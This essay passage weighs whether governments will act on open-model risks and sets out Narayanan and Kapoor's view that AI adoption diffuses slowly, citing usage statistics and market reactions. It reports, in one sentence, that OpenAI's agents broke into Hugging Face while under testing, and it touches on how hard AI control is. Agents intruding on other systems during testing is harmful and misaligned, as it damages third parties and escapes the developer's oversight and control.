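Governments are less certain to act than Alexander suggests. He advises against fighting for a ban now partly because supporters of open models are numerous and convinced that they are right. They would presumably remain so after a disaster and blame it on something else. The history of school shootings suggests that such opposition can prevent change even after many deaths. After the attack on Hugging Face, some authorities opened inquiries, but over a hundred companies signed the letter in favour of open models.

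He admits that it sounds callous to accept a few deaths or a billion-dollar hack for the sake of a warning. His advice makes most sense to people who agree that early action on open models would fail anyway.

### When alarm spreads faster than use

Another view is that institutions have more time than this implies. In September 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that a long chain of causes separates a gain in capability from its effects on society. In a talk of the same name on this work, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor, and individuals begin to use them. Finally, people and organisations slowly change how they work.

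Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Governments and employers can therefore influence the outcome at many points and need not worry so much about how fast the models improve. Since nobody can predict the social effects, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to build resilience, the ability to adapt to whatever happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but they may take years to use it well. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. They dismiss the chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million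 users in two months, because people often try a product out of curiosity when others are talking about it. According to Faster, Please!, fewer than one in five American business establishments used AI in early 2026.

They concede that AI still feels faster than earlier technologies, which they attribute to how people get access to it. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved. With AI, everyone gets each new ability at once and has to decide immediately whether to use it, even if most decide not to. This fits New York's schools, where the department had to take a position on ChatGPT within weeks because any pupil with a phone could already use it.

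The cases support the claim about slow adoption, but they also show that people can become alarmed before adoption happens. Investors sold Nvidia's shares a week after R1's release, before companies could have changed how many chips they bought. American officials called in the bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced a model that most banks could not use. The encryption scare did not depend on adoption. Investors and officials act on what they expect, so slow adoption gives them time to correct a mistaken reaction but does not prevent one.

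Adoption can also be fast, as the rapid fall in posting on Stack Overflow showed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, use of "thinking" models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model for its users automatically. A barrier that has held for a year can disappear when a company redesigns a menu, so it is risky for an institution to plan around the current rate of use.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on security, where a single capable attacker can do harm before anyone else has adopted the technology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so at least one serious harm came from development. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard. They could reply that OpenAI failed at ordinary things, such as acting on its own alarm, and that preventing the attack required no scientific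 breakthrough. That is a fair point, but OpenAI still did not prevent it despite its resources. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.
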